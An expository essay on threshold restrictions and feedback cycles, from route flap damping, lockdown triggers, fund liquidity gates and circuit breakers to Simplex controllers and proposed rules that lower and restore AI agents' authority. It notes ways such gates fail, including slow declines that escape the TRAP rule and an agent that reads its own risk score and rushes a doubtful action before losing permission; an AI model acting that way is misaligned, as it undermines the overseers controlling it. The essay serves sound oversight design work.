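By default, Cisco routers add 1,000 penalty points each time a route is withdrawn, suppress the route when its penalty exceeds 2,000, and reuse it when the penalty falls below 750. The penalty halves every 15 minutes. Three withdrawals in immediate succession give a penalty of 3,000, which takes 30 minutes to fall to 750, and the route is out of use until then. If the withdrawals come two minutes apart, some of the penalty decays between them, so it peaks at about 2,740 and the route returns 28 minutes after the last withdrawal.

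A route that flaps slowly may never trigger the rule. If it fails every s minutes, its penalty levels off at 1,000/(1 − 2^(−s/H)), where H is the half-life in minutes. With a half-life of 15 minutes, the penalty passes 2,000 only if the failures come less than 15 minutes apart, so a route that failed every 16 minutes could go on doing so indefinitely. Villamizar and colleagues therefore advise a half-life considerably longer than the interval between the flaps it is meant to catch.

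### How damping punished stable routes

*Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) showed that damping could put a route out of use for up to an hour if it was withdrawn just once and then announced again. For several years before that, operators had regarded damping as one of the main reasons for the internet's stability.

This happened because routers counted messages, and one failure can produce many. When a network withdraws a route, its neighbours at first have no information that their alternative routes depend on the same broken link. They switch to one alternative after another, announcing each, until none are left. A router further away receives a series of changes that looks just like flapping.

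Mao and colleagues describe five routers, all connected to each other, and a sixth attached to one of them. The first router withdraws its route once. The sixth then receives three announcements of new paths, worth 500 points each, and one withdrawal, worth 1,000. The resulting penalty of almost 2,500 exceeds Cisco's limit. Juniper, another router maker, set a higher limit of 3,000 but also added 1,000 points when a route was announced again, so the repair pushed the penalty over the limit.

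To protect stable routes, European operators had already recommended that routers wait for at least the fourth flap before suppressing a route. This did not help here, because a single failure could produce four flaps. In simulations that included this safeguard, damping always started somewhere in the five-router network, and recovery in larger networks of the same kind took up to an hour, compared with less than 30 seconds without damping. In a simulation of part of the real internet's layout, suppression occurred in 11 of 50 runs and raised the average recovery time from under 2 seconds to about 4 minutes.

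The effect depended heavily on the network's layout, and in one artificial network it almost disappeared when there were more than twelve routers. Mao and colleagues confirmed it on real Cisco and Juniper equipment. They also found thousands of message sequences in a single day's internet records that could have triggered it, although the records do not show how often routes were lost. Pei, Massey and Zhang later reached a similar conclusion from simulations, in which damping worked as intended only when a route flapped persistently, and a small number of flaps led to longer delays than expected.

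An AI gate could easily repeat this mistake. If it adds points for every suspicious log entry, and one failed action produces five entries, it will penalize one failure as if it had happened repeatedly.

Mao and colleagues proposed ignoring a run of changes in which each new path is worse than the last, because routers typically produce this pattern when they search for an alternative after a failure. In their simulations this removed the false suppressions, but detecting a truly unstable route took up to eight extra messages. The method also required routers to send each other information that BGP did not carry.

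### The later change in settings

In 2006 RIPE, the forum of European network operators, recommended turning damping off, and many operators did. A change much simpler than a new algorithm eventually revived it. For *Route Flap Damping Made Usable*, Pelsser, Maennel and colleagues attached a router to live internet traffic for a week in 2010 and had it calculate penalties without suppressing anything. Only 3% of address blocks caused 36% of the messages. Most blocks that passed 2,000 points stayed above that level for a total of no more than an hour that week, and the team suspected that many of them were recovering from a single event.

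The results became the basis of an internet standard, RFC 7196, by Pelsser, Bush and colleagues (2014), in *Making Route Flap Damping Usable*. It gives these estimates for different suppress thresholds:

| Suppress threshold | Address blocks suppressed during the week | Reduction in update messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 13.16% | 47% |
| 4,000 | 3.42% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 1.32% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 0.22% | 11% |

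Raising the threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 keeps two-fifths of the reduction in messages and suppresses only a tenth as many address blocks. The message reductions are estimates from one router that did not actually suppress anything, so they leave out how other routers would have responded. The difference in suppressed blocks is more reliable because it comes directly from the penalties.

RFC 7196 advises a suppression threshold of at least 6,000, or at least 12,000 for cautious operators. If a route is withdrawn once a minute, suppression begins at the seventh withdrawal with a threshold of 6,000 and at the seventeenth with 12,000, compared with the third at Cisco's default. The RFC also requires router makers to raise the maximum penalty to at least 50,000. Cisco's default maximum was 12,000, so a penalty could never have exceeded a threshold of 12,000.

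According to the standard, an attacker can create false flaps to get someone else's addresses suppressed, and higher thresholds make this only slightly harder. An AI gate has the same weakness if outsiders can send an agent text that raises its score. The standard also suggests a test mode, in which the router calculates what it would suppress but takes no action. Before switching on a new rule, operators of AI gates could use the same method to find out how much legitimate work it would block.

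Not every network adopted the better settings. RFC 7196 recommended that router makers keep their existing defaults to avoid breaking networks that relied on them, so operators had to change the settings themselves. In *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping*, Gray, Mosig and colleagues (2020) sent out test routes that flapped on a schedule and observed which networks suppressed them. They found that at least 9% of the networks they measured still used damping, but their method could not detect networks that damped only their own customers. Replies from almost 50 operators suggested that about 60% relied on the makers' defaults, 18 years after Mao and colleagues showed that those defaults could cause harm.

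## When the restriction changes the score

Even without noise, a restriction can cause oscillation by changing the score that triggers it. Suppose a company lets an AI agent make payments and bases the agent's risk score on the errors that staff caught in the last few weeks. When the score gets too high, the company withdraws the permission. The agent then makes no payments, so it makes no new errors, and the old ones gradually drop out of the count. The score falls, the company restores the permission, and the errors start again.

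This is a feedback cycle. Because the score came down, the company may think the restriction worked, but the agent is as error-prone as before. More accurate measurement doesn't help, since the score really did rise and fall.

### The size and length of the cycle

Suppose the score rises by *a* points a day while the company allows payments and falls by *b* points a day while it doesn't. The restriction starts at an upper threshold *U* and ends at a lower threshold *L*, so the hysteresis band is *W* = *U* − *L* points wide. A decision to start or end the restriction takes *d* days to have any effect, perhaps because error reports arrive late or a committee has to meet.

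1. The score reaches U but keeps rising for d more days, to a peak of U + ad.
2. The restriction takes effect and the score falls to L.
3. The score keeps falling for another d days, to a low of L − bd, before the permission returns and the score starts to rise again.

The swing from low to peak is therefore

W + (a + b)d.

The rise takes swing/a days and the fall takes swing/b days. Adding them gives the length of a full cycle:

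W(a + b)/(ab) + d(a + b)²/(ab).

With a = 1, b = 4, W = 10 and d = 2, the score swings by 20 points over a 25-day cycle. The permission is available for 20 of those days and withdrawn for 5. If the thresholds are 70 and 80, the score moves between 62 and 82. In the next table, a and b stay the same, while the band and the delay vary.

| Band | Delay | Swing | Days open | Days restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
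| None | 2 days | 10 points | 10 | 2.5 |
| 10 points | 2 days | 20 points | 20 | 5 |
| 20 points | 2 days | 30 points | 30 | 7.5 |
| 10 points | None | 10 points | 10 | 2.5 |
| 10 points | 7 days | 45 points | 45 | 11.25 |

Hysteresis makes the cycle slower and the swing wider, but it does not end the cycle. Slowing it is still useful because, with no band and no delay, the formula gives a cycle length of zero, and in practice the gate would switch at almost every check.

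In every row the restriction is in force for a fifth of the time. Over a full cycle the score has to fall as far as it rises, so a × (days open) must equal b × (days restricted), and the restricted share is always

a/(a + b).

Adjusting the thresholds only changes how the restricted days are grouped. To give users more access, an operator would have to make the score rise more slowly or fall faster.

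Other remedies for noise do no better here. A dwell time of up to five days changes nothing in the example, because each state already lasts that long. A dwell time of ten days doubles the swing to 40 points and the cycle to 50 days. Smoothing the score by averaging the last nine daily values has the same effect, because the average runs four days behind a steadily moving score and so raises the effective delay from two days to six.

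Real scores don't rise and fall at constant rates, but a system can still cycle. Gurevich and Ron (2017), in *Stability of Periodic Solutions for Hysteresis-Delay Differential Equations*, note that repeating solutions arise naturally in systems that contain a switch with hysteresis. In a laboratory test reported in *Backlash Identification in Two-Mass Systems by Delayed Relay Feedback* (2018), researchers set a switch on a geared machine to change over at speeds of plus and minus 0.1 radians per second. Delay in the control system made it change over at plus and minus 0.2 instead, and the machine settled into a steady cycle between those wider limits.

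This overshoot matters when the threshold marks a level of risk that nobody wants to exceed. The score peaks at U + ad. In the example, an operator who wants the score never to pass 80 should start the restriction at 78.

### Ways to end the cycle

One way to avoid this problem is to use a signal that the restriction does not affect. If the company counts errors per thousand payments instead of total errors, making fewer payments no longer lowers the score by itself. But if the company cuts payments by 90%, it has a tenth as many cases to judge from, and the random error in the rate is about three times as large. If it stops payments altogether, it has no rate to measure and would have to test the agent on simulated payments. Route flap damping on the internet avoids the problem because a router that has stopped using a route still receives reports of the route's failures and adds them to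 the penalty.

Another way is a graded response. The score rises by one point a day (a) with no restriction and falls by four (b) with a full one, so it should stay level at some strength in between. If the effect is proportional to the restriction's strength, that level is a/(a + b), or a fifth of full strength. Suppose the restriction grows steadily from nothing at a score of 70 to full strength at 80. The score then settles at 72, and users have a slightly limited permission all the time instead of a full permission that is repeatedly withdrawn and restored.

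A graded response can still oscillate if it is too steep for the delay. The standard condition for a system of this kind is that the range over which the restriction grows must be wider than

2(a + b)d/π,

which is about 6.4 points here. With a ten-point range, each swing is less than a quarter of the size of the one before, and the score soon settles. With a five-point range it would keep swinging, much as it does with a single threshold.

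The most complete solution is to remove the cause, for example by correcting the fault behind the payment errors, so that the score no longer rises when the permission returns. Before lifting a restriction, the company should ask what has changed and test whether the change works, because a low score after a month without payments is almost no evidence that the agent has improved.

Sometimes nobody can remove the cause yet, and a cycle may be better than a permanent restriction.

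### Lockdowns with separate on and off triggers

In March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues at Imperial College London modelled a deliberate cycle of this kind for the COVID-19 epidemic in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*. They simulated the spread of the virus through households, schools, workplaces and the wider community. They expected infections to rebound whenever the government relaxed its measures, and thought a vaccine might take 18 months or more.

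They therefore examined a policy with two triggers. Social distancing by the whole population and the closure of schools and universities would start when hospitals in Great Britain diagnosed more than a set number of new intensive-care cases in a week. These measures would end when the weekly number fell below a second, lower threshold. People with symptoms would isolate and their households would quarantine throughout the policy.

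In the case Ferguson and colleagues illustrated, the triggered measures started at 100 cases and stopped at 50. They assumed an R0 of 2.2, meaning that each infected person would infect 2.2 others on average if nobody took precautions. Under these assumptions, the triggered measures were in force about two-thirds of the time.

Their main results use a stop trigger at 25% of the start trigger. With a start trigger of 100 and all the measures in use, two simulated years looked like this:

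| R0 | Share of time with distancing | Peak intensive-care beds | Deaths | Deaths with no measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 61% | 1,300 | 8,300 | 410,000 |
| 2.2 | 66% | 1,600 | 10,000 | 460,000 |
| 2.4 | 77% | 1,800 | 13,000 | 510,000 |
| 2.6 | 84% | 1,800 | 16,000 | 550,000 |

The simple formula explains much of this. Infections grow and shrink by a percentage, so a and b are the rates at which the logarithm of weekly cases rises and falls. A share of two-thirds means cases grew about twice as fast without distancing as they fell with it. A more contagious virus raises a and lowers b, which both increase the share of time under restriction.

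The formula also predicts that the stop trigger affects neither the peak nor the share of time under restriction, and Ferguson and colleagues found the same. A lower stop trigger lengthened both the periods of distancing and the periods without it. It also saved lives, because cases were lower on average. With an R0 of 2.4 and a start trigger of 400, lowering the stop trigger from 75% to 25% of the start trigger reduced deaths from 51,000 to 39,000.

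Delay greatly increased the peak. Ferguson and colleagues estimated that a new measure takes two to three weeks to affect hospital cases. They assumed that intensive care stays last ten days, so a steady 100 new cases a week would fill about 143 beds. The simulated peak, at an R0 of 2.2, was 1,600 beds, or 11 times as many. That is about what the lag should produce, since infections that double every five days, as they assumed for the start of the epidemic, multiply by 7 in two weeks and by 18 in three.

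A start trigger therefore has to be far below the level the government wants to avoid. Great Britain could provide roughly 5,000 intensive-care beds in an emergency, but Ferguson and colleagues concluded that it would have to act before weekly intensive-care admissions passed 200. At an R0 of 2.2, raising the start trigger from 60 to 400 weekly admissions would have cut the share of time under distancing only from 70% to 62%, but increased deaths from 6,900 to 31,000.

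The two-trigger rule had an advantage over a fixed-length lockdown because it adjusted itself if the virus turned out to be more or less contagious than expected. An AI company that doesn't know how fast incidents will build up could value a trigger for the same reason.

The simulation is good evidence of how such a rule behaves under stated assumptions, but weaker evidence of how a country would behave, because it fixed in advance how much people would reduce their contacts under each measure. Ferguson and colleagues warned that the real effects would depend critically on people's responses, and that many people would probably change their behaviour without a government order. People can also respond to a restriction before it starts, in which case a trigger may bring about the event it was meant to prevent.

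### Money market funds and the 30% line

Money market funds hold short-term debt, and investors use them much like bank accounts because they can normally withdraw at any time. "Prime" funds lend mainly to companies and banks. During the 2008 financial crisis, investors rushed to withdraw from prime funds, and in 2014 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule meant to prevent another such run. The rule took effect in 2016.

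The rule's signal was a fund's weekly liquid assets, the share of its holdings that it could turn into cash within a week. If this fell below 30%, the fund's board could charge a withdrawal fee of up to 2% or suspend withdrawals for up to ten business days. Below 10%, a 1% fee applied unless the board decided against it. The rule had no hysteresis, since the board had to lift the restriction the business day after the share returned to 30%. Funds published the figure daily, so investors could see when it was nearing 30%.

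An investor who expected others to withdraw had a reason to go first. If a fund has assets of $100 million, 40% of them liquid, and pays withdrawals only from the liquid part, its liquid share falls to 30% once investors have taken out about $14 million. Anyone still in the fund at that point might lose access to their money. Fear of a restriction can therefore push the signal towards the trigger, whereas in the payments example the restriction pulled the signal back.

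In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors withdrew about $100 billion, or 30% of assets, from publicly offered institutional prime funds in two weeks. According to the SEC's *Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023), no fund charged a fee or stopped withdrawals, but the possibility of either appears to have encouraged investors to leave.

The 30% line also changed how fund managers behaved. They held liquid assets for emergencies, but using them would have brought the fund closer to the line. The SEC found that this gave managers a reason to keep those assets and sell longer-term debt instead, when hardly anyone was buying it. One company told the SEC that removing the link between the line and the restrictions would free another 30% of assets for use in a crisis.

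The most detailed evidence comes from *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021), in which four Federal Reserve economists compared daily withdrawals from institutional prime funds before and during the run. In normal weeks, a fund's share of weekly liquid assets made no difference to withdrawals. During the run, a fund whose share was 6.5 percentage points lower lost an extra 0.9% of its assets a day, about a third of the average daily outflow. The effect was stronger close to the threshold. Among funds below 40%, the same 6.5-point difference went with an extra 2% a day, a third more than among funds above 50%.

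Li and colleagues tested whether investors were simply avoiding funds that were short of cash, regardless of the rule. They found that daily liquid assets, the share that a fund could turn into cash overnight, had no measurable effect on withdrawals. A worried investor should care about this figure even more, but no fee or suspension depended on it. In the run of 2008, before the rule existed, withdrawals did not speed up as funds approached 30%. The results also held when the analysis used only changes in liquidity from debts already due for repayment on a given day, which the panic could not have affected.

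This is strong evidence that the line made the run worse, but not that it caused the run. Institutional prime funds also lost about 30% of their assets in two weeks in 2008, when there was no such line. The SEC lists other reasons investors left in 2020, including fear of a recession and a need for cash, and some funds with plenty of liquid assets had large outflows too. There is also little evidence about what happens after a fund crosses the line. Li and colleagues found only one that did. It imposed no restriction, investors kept leaving, and it later closed.

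Before the SEC voted on the rule in 2014, commissioner Kara Stein warned that allowing funds to suspend withdrawals "could actually increase an investor's incentive to redeem". Two of the five commissioners voted against the rule. Li and colleagues also cite several earlier papers with similar warnings.

In 2023 the SEC abolished temporary suspensions and removed the link between the 30% line and fees. It also raised the minimum for weekly liquid assets from 30% to 50%. Institutional prime and tax-exempt funds must now charge a fee when net withdrawals exceed 5% of their assets. This is still a threshold, but the SEC argues that investors will find it harder to predict when it will be crossed. They can see yesterday's withdrawals, but today's depend on the separate decisions of many other people.

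The argument is reasonable for normal times but weaker for a crisis. In one week of March 2020, publicly offered institutional prime funds lost about 20% of their assets, an average of 4% per working day. An investor who saw heavy withdrawals on Tuesday had good reason to expect more on Wednesday. The change from suspensions to fees may matter more than the change of signal. The SEC's evidence suggests that investors feared suspensions, which prevent them from leaving, more than fees, which make leaving more expensive.

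Users of an AI service could react in the same way. If a provider announced that it would withdraw a tool when reported incidents reached 100 a month, customers who saw the count at 95 might hurry to finish their riskiest work, and so push the count to 100. Buyers stockpile chips before an expected export limit for the same reason. Publishing a threshold helps people plan, but also publishing a live count may do more harm than good.

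### China's four-day circuit breaker

A stock-market circuit breaker stops trading when prices move too far, to give investors time to calm down. China introduced one for its whole market on 1 January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, rose or fell 5% from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if the change reached 7%.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the index hit the 5% limit at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and the index hit the 7% limit at 1:33. On 7 January it reached 5% at 9:42 a.m. and 7% at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed and less than half an hour after the market opened. The Chinese regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening, after four trading days, and said it had amplified the market's swings, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland.

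Economists call the suspected cause the magnet effect. As prices approach the limit, investors sell at once because they fear being unable to sell later, and this drives prices to the limit. The Chinese design made this more likely because its two limits were only two percentage points apart. After the first halt, investors had very little time to sell before a further fall would close the market for the day.

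Researchers disagree about whether the effect occurred. In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues examined second-by-second trading in contracts based on the index. As the index fell towards a limit, the next price change was no more likely to be downward, and ordinary volatility stayed about the same. By those two measures, which most earlier studies used, there was no magnet effect. But sudden price jumps became more likely close to the limit. In a comparison period with a similarly large fall but no circuit breaker, the distance to the same levels made no significant difference.

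Jian and colleagues also found that more investors wanted to trade immediately as a halt approached, but offers to trade with them did not increase, which fits the theory that people were rushing to get out. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Kim, Suardi and Zhao found that the halts failed to steady the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility.

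Results from other markets are also mixed. Jian and colleagues list three studies that found no magnet effect and several that found one, but most concern limits on single shares, because halts of a whole market are rare. The Chinese evidence comes from only two days with halts, a few months after the index had crashed by 45%. Prices might have fallen a long way on those days under any rule. The finding about jumps is the most convincing, since the comparison period helps rule out a general effect of falling prices. It is also the most relevant to a designer, because a few sudden jumps are enough to trigger a halt even if the average price movement looks normal.

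The evidence from money market funds is better because it covers many funds at different distances from the threshold and includes a similar run from before the threshold existed. In both cases, the people affected could see the signal, knew the trigger and could act before it was reached. An AI agent that can read its own risk score would be in the same position, and might take a doubtful action early, before it lost permission. An operator can reduce this risk by hiding the score, although an agent that gets a refusal may still infer that it is near the threshold.

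### Feedback cycles in AI restrictions

There is very little direct evidence of feedback cycles in AI restrictions. No published study appears to have followed a working AI gate or legal tier through repeated cycles and shown that the restriction itself was changing the signal. The reasons to expect such cycles come from the arithmetic and from the behaviour of other systems.

A restriction can cycle on and off only if its score builds up with use and fades without it, as a count of incidents, complaints or blocked requests over the last month does. Training compute cannot cause a cycle, because it never falls. A gate that scores each request separately cannot cause one either, unless its refusals change what the agent asks for next. An operator who suspects a cycle should record how much people use the system as well as its score. If the score falls only when use falls, and starts to climb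 again each time the permission returns, the restriction is probably hiding the problem without solving it.

The closest public example of a repeated on-off restriction comes from Waymo, a robotaxi company that began offering passengers freeway rides in California in November 2025. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company has since paused driverless freeway rides nationwide twice. The first pause came in May 2026, after incidents involving construction zones. Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed the rides starting in late July.

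On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets the same day. The company says the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. Its cars kept carrying passengers on city streets.

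The rides had stopped for about two months, run for about three and a half, and stopped again. This looks like the cycle in the payments example, but events triggered the restrictions, not a score that crossed a threshold. There is also no sign that the regulator took a quiet summer as proof of safety. Incomplete corrections are a likelier explanation for the second pause, since the department said that cars kept entering construction zones despite them. Two pauses are too few to establish a pattern.

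The case shows why a count of incidents would be a poor test for ending such a ban. While driverless cars are kept off freeways, none will enter freeway construction zones, however bad the software is. California's condition avoids this problem. The restrictions will stay until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the faults behind them, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

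Waymo can also collect relevant evidence, because it still tests its cars on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Its past record is less useful evidence. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, but Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that the software and vehicles change constantly, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of those miles.

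## AI agents that lose authority quickly and regain it slowly

Waymo lost its freeway rides within days but has to prove that its corrections work before it gets them back. Several designs for AI agents similarly reduce an agent's authority at once after one bad sign and require a longer record of good results to restore it.

The usual justification for removing authority quickly and restoring it slowly is that missing a danger does more harm than restricting an agent needlessly. If it does 20 times as much harm, an operator should restrict an agent whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1 in 21, or 4.8%. This argument supports a low threshold for restriction, but it does not explain why authority should return more slowly than it is removed.

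A better reason is that a failed check is usually stronger evidence than a passed one. Suppose that 2% of agents are faulty, that faulty agents fail 30% of safety checks and sound agents fail 1%, and that the operator lets an agent work only while its chance of being faulty is below 4.8%. One failure raises that chance from 2% to 38%. Each pass then lowers it only slightly, because faulty agents also pass most checks, and the agent needs eight consecutive passes to get back below 4.8%. If the fault is harder to detect and faulty agents fail only 5% of checks, one failure raises the chance to 9%, and recovery takes 18 passes.

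### Handing control back to an unverified controller

Control engineers have worked on this problem for decades using the Simplex architecture, which pairs a controller that performs well but hasn't been verified as safe with a simpler, trusted one. A decision module monitors the machine and switches to the trusted controller before the unverified one can do anything the trusted one could not recover from. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its trusted controller performs one fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards.

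The takeover rule follows from physics, but when to hand control back is less obvious. According to Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, the original design kept the unverified controller disabled after it proposed an unrecoverable action, until someone re-enabled it by hand. Handing control back as soon as the danger passed would avoid that wait, but control could then keep switching between the two controllers near the boundary.

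Phan and colleagues therefore required more than the absence of danger before handing control back. In one simulation, a neural network drove a small rover among obstacles, and the trusted controller could brake. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover needed 0.2 metres to stop. Adding a safety distance of 0.2 metres and 0.01 metres for gaps between sensors gave a threshold of 0.41 metres, and the trusted controller braked if the next step would bring an obstacle within that distance. The neural network regained control only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.4 metres form a hysteresis band, as wide as the distance the rover could travel in five control steps.

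In a simulation of an artificial pancreas, a device that gives insulin to people with diabetes, the decision module used a forecast instead. It simulated what the neural network would do over the next ten time steps and returned control to it only if no takeover would be necessary in that time.

The team also retrained the neural network while the trusted controller was in charge. After about 71,000 updates, rover journeys that would have needed a takeover fell from 100 to 8 in 1,000. In the pancreas simulation, 250 of the first 400 runs led to a takeover, and none of the remaining 9,600 did. Unlike a waiting period alone, this retraining removes the cause of the restriction.

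A waiting period is simpler, and Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) derive one from simulations in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*. Their delivery robot has to stay within a metre of its planned path. They simulated the trusted controller about 1.2 million times from different starting positions. Within the region where it could reliably recover, they found that it needed at most 12.45 seconds to return to the path, so they used that figure as the waiting period, or dwell time, after each takeover.

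The rule worked in simulation, but it slowed the vehicle down. On a square track, a deliberately undertrained controller strayed up to 2.75 metres from the path when it drove alone, and at most 0.94 metres under the Simplex rule. A fully trained controller averaged 0.73 metres per second alone but only 0.49 under the rule, the same as the trusted controller by itself. The dwell time probably explains much of the slowdown. At the trusted controller's speed, the vehicle covers about six metres in the 12.45-second dwell time, and the straight sections of the track were only 7.5 to 10 metres long, so a takeover at each corner would last for most of the next straight section.

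The 0.94 metres was also more than the 0.68 metres that the analysis had predicted, because the simulated paths used to calculate the worst-case waiting time did not include such sharp turns.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design that drops the fixed wait. The trusted controller hands back control once the robot's position and direction are well inside a region where its recovery is mathematically certain. A ratio below one sets how far inside the robot must be, which again creates a hysteresis band. Because the handback depends on recovery, the robot regains its freedom sooner when it recovers quickly.

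Phan and colleagues point out that the rule for handing back control does not affect safety in their design, because the decision module still checks every action and can always take over again. AI agents rarely have that protection. Nobody can calculate in advance which states a company's records could be recovered from, and stopping an agent after it has deleted a database does not undo the deletion. Restoring authority too early is therefore more dangerous for an agent than for the rover.

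### A proposed rule for agents

*Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, August 2026) proposes a rule under which AI agents lose authority quickly and regain it slowly. The document is an Internet-Draft, the format in which people submit ideas to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. It is one person's proposal. No IETF group has adopted it, and it expires on 25 February 2027 unless the author renews it.

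Under the draft, each kind of action has a required level of oversight. An agent might act alone, prepare an action for a human to confirm, or have to wait for a human to authorise it. The signal is the share of recent checks on the agent's work that it passed, and the rule has two distinct thresholds:

1. If a check fails, or the pass rate drops below the lower threshold, oversight rises by one level immediately.
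2. If the pass rate is between the thresholds, nothing changes.
3. If the pass rate stays above the upper threshold for a set number of evaluations in a row, oversight may fall by one level.

Zagarella uses the cost argument to justify tightening restrictions quickly, and justifies relaxing them slowly on the grounds that an agent should regain trust through "demonstrated performance rather than by the mere passage of time". This improves on route flap damping, where the penalty fades with time alone. Requiring demonstrated performance also helps against feedback cycles, provided the agent still does enough supervised work for the checks to be informative.

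The first two steps can conflict. Suppose the thresholds are 90% and 98%, and an agent fails one check in 20. Its 95% pass rate falls between the thresholds, so the second step leaves oversight unchanged, but the draft also requires oversight to rise after any failure. An implementer would have to decide which step takes priority.

Tightening oversight after every failure can also keep a sound agent under strict oversight. Suppose each failure raises oversight by one level, and N passes in a row lower it by one. If failures are independent, oversight rises faster than it falls whenever the chance of passing N checks in a row is below one half. For an agent that wrongly fails 2% of checks, this happens once N reaches 35, and the agent would drift towards the strictest level. Zagarella warns that waiting too long to lower oversight makes recovery from a false failure "disproportionately slow",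 and recommends adjusting the wait to the seriousness of the action's consequences.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) is more tolerant of single errors. It gives an agent a separate level of autonomy for each skill, from only observing people at work to acting on its own. The system lowers the level automatically when people have to correct too large a share of the agent's output, or when its work becomes too unlike what it has done before. Weber and Taneja used a rate of corrections so that ordinary errors would not make the level oscillate. The agent moves up only if its correction rate is low and falling and a person approves the promotion. In *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), too, a human authorises each promotion, but reducing autonomy needs no approval.

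Human approval slows promotion, but it does not guarantee that the evidence for it is good. Weber and Taneja note that few corrections can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped reading carefully, and they recommend occasional planted tests to tell which. Their formula also requires the correction rate to be lower than it was three periods earlier, so an agent that never needed correction could not qualify for promotion. Their pilot measured the quality of an agent's answers and did not test the rules for promotion and demotion.

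### What happened in 100 simulated declines

The most detailed test of an asymmetric rule is a November 2026 study by Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*. Their rule is called TRAP, for Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy. At regular intervals it calculates a readiness score from an agent's trust T, stability S and risk R, each between 0 and 1:

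g = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R.

Five cutoffs (0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80) divide the scores into six levels of authority, from 0 to 5. A score of 0.55, for example, matches level 3. An agent starts at the level that matches its first score. After that, TRAP applies these steps in order:

1. If the score has fallen by more than 0.10 since the last interval, cut the agent's authority to the level that matches the new score, unless it is already lower.
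2. Otherwise, if the score is at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's present level, count one good reading. After three good readings in a row, raise the agent by one level and start counting again.
3. Otherwise, leave the level alone and reset the count to zero.

Shihab and colleagues compared this with a symmetric rule, which requires three readings in a row to raise or lower the level. To lower it, those readings must be more than 0.05 below the current level's bottom edge. They tested both rules on the same 100 simulated histories, each 100 intervals long. At interval 40, trust and stability suddenly dropped and risk rose, which lowered the score by about 0.31 on average. Recovery began at interval 60.

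TRAP restricted the agent in the same interval as the drop in all 100 histories. The symmetric rule took two intervals longer because it waited for a third reading. Surprisingly, TRAP also began restoring authority sooner, an average of 10.72 intervals after recovery began, compared with 17.14 for the symmetric rule.

This does not mean that agents under TRAP got all their authority back sooner. The likely explanation is that TRAP had cut deeper. Suppose an agent at level 3 drops to a score of 0.18. TRAP puts it at level 0 immediately. The symmetric rule lowers it to level 2 and then to level 1, where it stays, because a further cut would need a score below 0.15. During recovery, TRAP can raise its agent once the score reaches 0.25, while the symmetric rule has to wait for 0.40. TRAP's first promotion therefore only brings the agent to a level that it never lost under the symmetric rule.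 In the direct comparison, TRAP restored authority earlier in 34 histories and at the same time in 65. (In the remaining one, the symmetric rule never restored any.)

Because TRAP promoted agents earlier, it made a larger share of its promotions at low trust. After recovery began, 55.5% of its promotions came while trust was still below 0.60, compared with 48.0% under the symmetric rule. The team chose the 0.60 cutoff for its evaluation, and nobody has shown that it separates safe agents from unsafe ones.

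Operators can make TRAP wait longer before promoting an agent. Raising the required margin from 0.03 to 0.07 delayed the first promotion from 9.18 to 12.57 intervals, and requiring four good readings instead of two delayed it from 9.48 to 11.74. Changing the size of the drop that triggers a restriction from 0.05 to 0.15 made no difference to restriction or recovery, which is unsurprising because most of the simulated drops were far larger.

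### A decline too slow to trigger the rule

The team then spread the same decline over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. Recovery began 20 intervals after the decline started. The next table gives the average number of those 20 intervals in which the agent had more authority than its score supported. The last column is for an agent whose level never changed.

| Length of the decline | TRAP | Symmetric rule | Fixed level |
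|---|---|---|---|
| 1 interval | 0.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 | 17.9 |
| 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 | 15.4 |

TRAP restricted the agent in only 4 of the 100 histories when the decline took 5 intervals, and in none when it took 10 or 20. It gave about as little protection as no rule. In the slowest declines, the agent held excess authority for fewer intervals only because the score took longer to fall below the agent's level.

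TRAP fails to catch slow declines because it can reduce authority only when the score drops by more than 0.10 in a single interval, however low the score is. An agent whose score falls from 0.60 to 0.10 in ten steps of 0.05 stays at level 3, even though a score of 0.10 corresponds to level 0.

More frequent checks make this worse. Suppose a score falls steadily by 0.30 over two seconds. A gate that checks once a second measures two drops of 0.15 and restricts the agent, but a gate that checks four times a second measures eight drops of less than 0.04, each too small to trigger the restriction. An operator who speeds up the monitoring for extra safety could disable the restriction.

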